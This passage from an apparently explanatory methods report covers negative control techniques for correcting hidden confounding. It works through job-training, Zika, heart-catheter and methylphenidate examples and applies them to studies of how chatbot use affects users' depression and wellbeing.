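In the counselling example, people in a low mood might remember more sessions than they had. If AI use lowered mood and so added 0.04 SD to the number of sessions reported, only 0.06 SD of the control gap would be bias, and k = 1 would leave a gap in symptoms of 0.10 SD instead of 0.06. If a researcher could only narrow k to between 0.5 and 2, and the effect on the control to between 0 and 0.04 SD, the corrected gap would range from −0.04 to 0.13 SD, before allowing for sampling error.

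Rohde and Hazlett tested the method on a 1970s job-training programme for disadvantaged American workers, using the result of a randomised experiment as the benchmark. They replaced the experiment's control group with men from a national survey and used earnings in 1975, before the training, as the negative control outcome.

| Method | Estimated effect on 1978 earnings ($) |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment, adjusted | 1,671 |
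| Survey comparison, adjusted for recorded traits | below −5,000 |
| Subtraction with k = 0.5 | −1,249 |
| Difference-in-differences in dollars | 2,087 |
| Subtraction with k = 1 | 3,428 |

People often sign up for training just after losing income, so trainees' earnings were probably unusually low in 1975 and would have partly recovered without the training. Rohde and Hazlett therefore expected less bias in 1978 than in 1975 and put k between 0.5 and 1. The resulting range of estimates contains the experimental result and removes the impression that training cost men thousands of dollars. It also contains zero, so it could not have settled whether the programme worked. Rohde and Hazlett knew the experimental result when they chose the range for k, although their argument for it does not depend on that knowledge.

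From the experiment they calculated that the true k was 0.81. Difference-in-differences came close by luck. It did not account for the hidden difference shrinking to 81% of its earlier size or for the spread of earnings growing by 17%, and the two errors nearly cancelled (0.81 × 1.17 ≈ 0.95). When they used unemployment in 1975 as the control, the true k was 0.33, so a value that suits one control can be badly wrong for another.

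Someone who tries a companion app after a bad month is like the trainee who has just lost income. If the control is the depression score from that month, the gap between new users and non-users will probably shrink even if the app does nothing, so k should be below 1. If the control is a score from 2021, before the bad patch, k is probably above 1.

Researchers who have both earlier scores can use them to set limits on the effect. Suppose people who started using the app scored 0.05 SD higher than others in 2021, 0.20 SD higher just before they started and 0.16 SD higher six months later. If the gap without the app would have ended up between its two earlier sizes, the effect lies between 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04 SD and 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11 SD. The limits fail if the people who started were still getting worse when they found the app, because the gap would then have grown past 0.20 SD without the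 app.

Rohde and Hazlett also calculate which values of k would overturn a conclusion. In 2016, the birth rate was 3.4 per 1,000 people higher in a Brazilian state with many Zika infections than in a state that had reported none the year before. With the 2014 birth rate as the control, the estimated effect of Zika becomes negative once k exceeds about 0.7. Arguing that Zika did not reduce births therefore requires a k below about 0.7, which Rohde and Hazlett consider hard to defend.

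### Estimating k from wellbeing itself

The guidance by Bots and colleagues includes the control outcome calibration approach, which estimates the correction from the data. It assumes that the wellbeing people would have had without the chatbot reflects their hidden traits. Researchers guess an effect of the chatbot, subtract it from users' wellbeing, and check whether users and non-users with the same remaining wellbeing still differ on the negative control outcome. They try other guesses until the difference disappears, then report the final guess as their estimate.

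The method requires that the chatbot change everyone's wellbeing by the same amount, and that wellbeing without the chatbot account for everything that links chatbot use to the control. Wellbeing scores fall far short of the second requirement. In the useless-chatbot example at the start of the report, selection alone produced a control gap of 0.20 SD. If wellbeing varies by 1 SD within each group, the hidden trait, temperament, accounts for only 9% of that variation. People with equal wellbeing therefore differ a lot in temperament, and comparing them still leaves a control gap of 0.18 SD. The gap disappears only if we guess that the chatbot lowers wellbeing by 1.5 SD, so the estimate would be a large harm even though the chatbot has no effect.

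Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that random measurement error in the outcome is enough to bias the method, and that the bias grows as the effect varies more from person to person. Short mood questionnaires have plenty of this error, so the method is a poor choice for chatbot research.

### Pairing a control outcome with a control exposure

Proximal causal inference estimates k by adding a negative control exposure that reflects the same hidden trait as the negative control outcome. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* illustrates this with influenza vaccination, where the hidden trait is how readily people look after their health. Hospital admission for injury is the control outcome, and a history of annual check-ups is the control exposure. Check-ups prevent neither injuries nor influenza, so among people with the same vaccination status, any link between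 check-ups and admission for either comes from the hidden trait. Dividing the link with influenza admission by the link with injury admission gives k.

A control exposure does not have to be something people take up, provided that it reflects the hidden trait and has no effect on either outcome. To study personal conversations with chatbots and depression, researchers could measure:

- chatbot use, preferably from records;
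- a current depression score, as the main outcome;
- a depression score from 2021, as the control outcome;
- a relative's rating of how lonely the person seemed in 2021, as the control exposure;
- age, income, education and the other usual traits.

The relative's rating reflects long-standing distress but cannot itself cause depression. It also comes from a different person than the scores do, so a respondent's tendency to choose high numbers cannot make the two correlate.

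Liu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference*, set out the calculation as two ordinary regressions:

1. Regress the control outcome on chatbot use and the control exposure, and calculate the control outcome that this regression predicts for each person.
2. Regress the main outcome on chatbot use and the predicted control outcome. The coefficient on chatbot use is the corrected effect.

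The actual 2021 score contains random error, so simply adjusting for that score would not remove all of the bias. The prediction leaves this error out.

For example, suppose the first regression gives this prediction, in SD:

predicted 2021 score = 0.10 × use + 0.20 × rating

Suppose also that a regression of the current score on the same two variables gives 0.16 × use + 0.30 × rating. The rating has no effect of its own, so k = 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The second step amounts to rewriting the current score in terms of the prediction:

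0.16 × use + 0.30 × rating = 0.01 × use + 1.5 × predicted 2021 score

Almost the whole gap of 0.16 SD was selection, and the corrected effect is 0.01 SD.

The accuracy of the corrected effect depends on the rating. If a third of the rating's link with current symptoms came from family conflict that began after 2021, the true k would be 1 and the true effect 0.06 SD. A rating that is only weakly linked to the two scores is a bigger problem, because small errors in those links can change k a lot. If the links were 0.04 and 0.06, k would still be 1.5, but an error of 0.02 in the smaller link could raise k to 3 and change the corrected effect to −0.14 SD. The calculation also assumes a single hidden trait. A study that has to correct for both distress and prosperity needs at least one pair of controls for each, such as tax records and local house prices for prosperity.

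Liu and colleagues show that if the chatbot can change the control outcome, the regressions cannot separate its effect on the main outcome from k times its effect on the control outcome. With k = 1.5, if the chatbot raised the control outcome by 0.04 SD, the corrected effect would be 0.06 SD too low.

Air pollution researchers can use future pollution as a control exposure because it cannot affect today's asthma. This method works only if the outcome does not influence later exposure, and asthma attacks do not change pollution levels. Next year's chatbot use may not meet this condition in studies of depression, because depressed people may well turn to chatbots.

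The standard demonstration uses data on 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter threaded into the heart during their first day in intensive care. The hidden trait is how ill the patients were. After ordinary adjustment, the catheter was associated with 1.25 fewer days of survival in the first 30 (standard error 0.28). *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) used four blood-test results as controls, two in each role, and estimated a loss of 1.80 days (standard error 0.43).

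The correction is hard to interpret. If doctors gave catheters to the sickest patients, removing the influence of hidden illness should have made the catheter look less harmful, but the correction made it look more harmful. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate, −2.64 to −0.96, also includes the uncorrected one. Liu and colleagues describe how they assigned roles to the blood tests as ad hoc. Hospitals drew the blood in the same 24 hours as they placed the catheter, so the catheter may have affected some of the results.

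Penning de Vries and Groenwold found that paired controls can leave more bias than no correction at all when the method's conditions fail, for instance when there are more hidden traits than the controls can represent. *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026) applies paired controls to HIV prevention trials that compare participants with people outside the trial. The unmeasured confounder is the local risk of catching HIV, and infection with another sexually transmitted disease can serve as the control outcome. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) extends the method to pairs of variables that may affect each other, as loneliness and chatbot use may.

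Researchers who have only one kind of control can estimate a range for the effect instead of a single value. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) derives limits on the effect from either kind alone, and with only a control exposure it still finds that the catheter shortened survival. Penning de Vries and Groenwold likewise suggest that a range based on weaker assumptions may sometimes be preferable to an exact answer based on strong ones.

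### Calibrating against many controls

With empirical calibration, researchers skip the search for one ideal control and measure how wrong their method usually is. Schuemie, in *Method Validity*, describes the procedure used by OHDSI, a research network that analyses medical records:

1. Run the main analysis on many negative controls.
2. Fit a bell curve to the resulting false effects, after allowing for the chance error in each. Its average μ is the typical bias, and its standard deviation σ shows how much the bias varies between controls.
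3. Subtract μ from the main estimate, and increase its standard error from τ to √(τ² + σ²).

To calibrate confidence intervals, the network also creates positive controls by adding simulated cases to the records of exposed patients. For example, doubling the number of ingrowing nails in these records creates a known twofold effect. Comparing estimates with known effects of different sizes shows whether the bias changes with the size of the true effect.

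Berthod, Loppinet and colleagues (2026), in *Methylphenidate and Long‐Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases*, used calibration to study methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They compared 212,216 people in France who started the drug with 636,648 people of the same sex and age who did not take it. Over about four years, the drug was associated with 2.37 times the rate of cardiovascular disease (95% interval 2.21 to 2.54), after adjustment for recorded illnesses and other medicines.

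They then ran the same analysis on 26 conditions that the drug should not cause, including appendicitis, hernia and scoliosis. The drug appeared to significantly raise the risk of 13 of them and lower the risk of none. Calibration reduced the main estimate to 1.85 and widened its interval to 1.55–2.21.

The published figures imply a typical false hazard ratio of about 1.28 (2.37 / 1.85), with about 95% of false ratios between 1.09 and 1.51. By this reckoning, bias cannot explain the whole association, because 2.37 is far above that range.

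That conclusion holds only if the bias on heart disease resembles the bias on hernias. Berthod and colleagues think some of the bias arises because people who take the drug see doctors more often, so more of their illnesses of every kind are diagnosed. But high blood pressure accounted for over half of the cardiovascular cases, and existing guidance tells doctors to check the blood pressure of patients on this drug. Doctors therefore look for the main outcome in users but do not look for hernias in the same way, so 1.85 could still be too high. Berthod and colleagues also assumed that ADHD itself does not affect the heart. They say nobody appears to have studied this separately from the medication. If ADHD does affect the heart, the 26 controls may not reveal it.

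### Objections to calibration

Lipsitch and other epidemiologists want each control to share the confounders of the main comparison, and the methylphenidate study shows why. Schuemie replies that nobody knows the full set of confounders in real data, and that a control with exactly the same set probably does not exist. OHDSI instead aims for 50 to 100 controls, assuming that such a varied list will include the kinds of bias that affect the main result. This is reasonable protection against an unlucky choice of control, but a longer list doesn't help if none of the controls shares the main bias.

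Calibration seems to make studies agree more. Schuemie reports on a large project that estimated the effects of many depression treatments in several databases. Before calibration, 58% of the estimates showed little inconsistency between databases, and afterwards 83% did. Some of this improvement is automatic, because researchers judge inconsistency by comparing the differences between estimates with their margins of error, and calibration usually widens those margins. Closer agreement is therefore better evidence that the original intervals were too narrow than that the corrected estimates are more accurate.

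Schuemie acknowledges that the simulated positive controls also omit some errors that occur with real effects, such as changes in how accurately records capture an illness. He argues that real positive controls are worse, because researchers seldom know the exact size of the effect and doctors who know about a side effect try to prevent it.

Medical researchers often treat a lack of evidence that a drug causes a condition as a sign that it doesn't. Schuemie considers this safe only when both have been studied extensively, and warns that for a completely new drug the lack of evidence may reflect ignorance. This is a further difficulty with chatbots, because few outcomes have been studied extensively in relation to them. Researchers could use events from before 2022 instead, but it would be hard to find 50 different ones that people remember accurately.

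The bell curve may not fit the biases either. Medical controls are mostly illnesses, and in the French data every significant bias pointed the same way. In a chatbot study, the biases on controls related to prosperity and to distress would probably point in opposite directions. Suppose users look 0.10 SD better off on ten prosperity controls and 0.10 SD worse off on ten distress controls. The biases average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10 SD, so calibration would leave the gap in depressive symptoms at 0.16 SD and widen its interval to between −0.05 and 0.37.

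If depression shared only the distress bias, the right correction would leave an estimate of 0.06 SD. A researcher could get that figure by calibrating against only the ten distress controls, but would first have to argue that the same hidden traits affect both depression and those controls.
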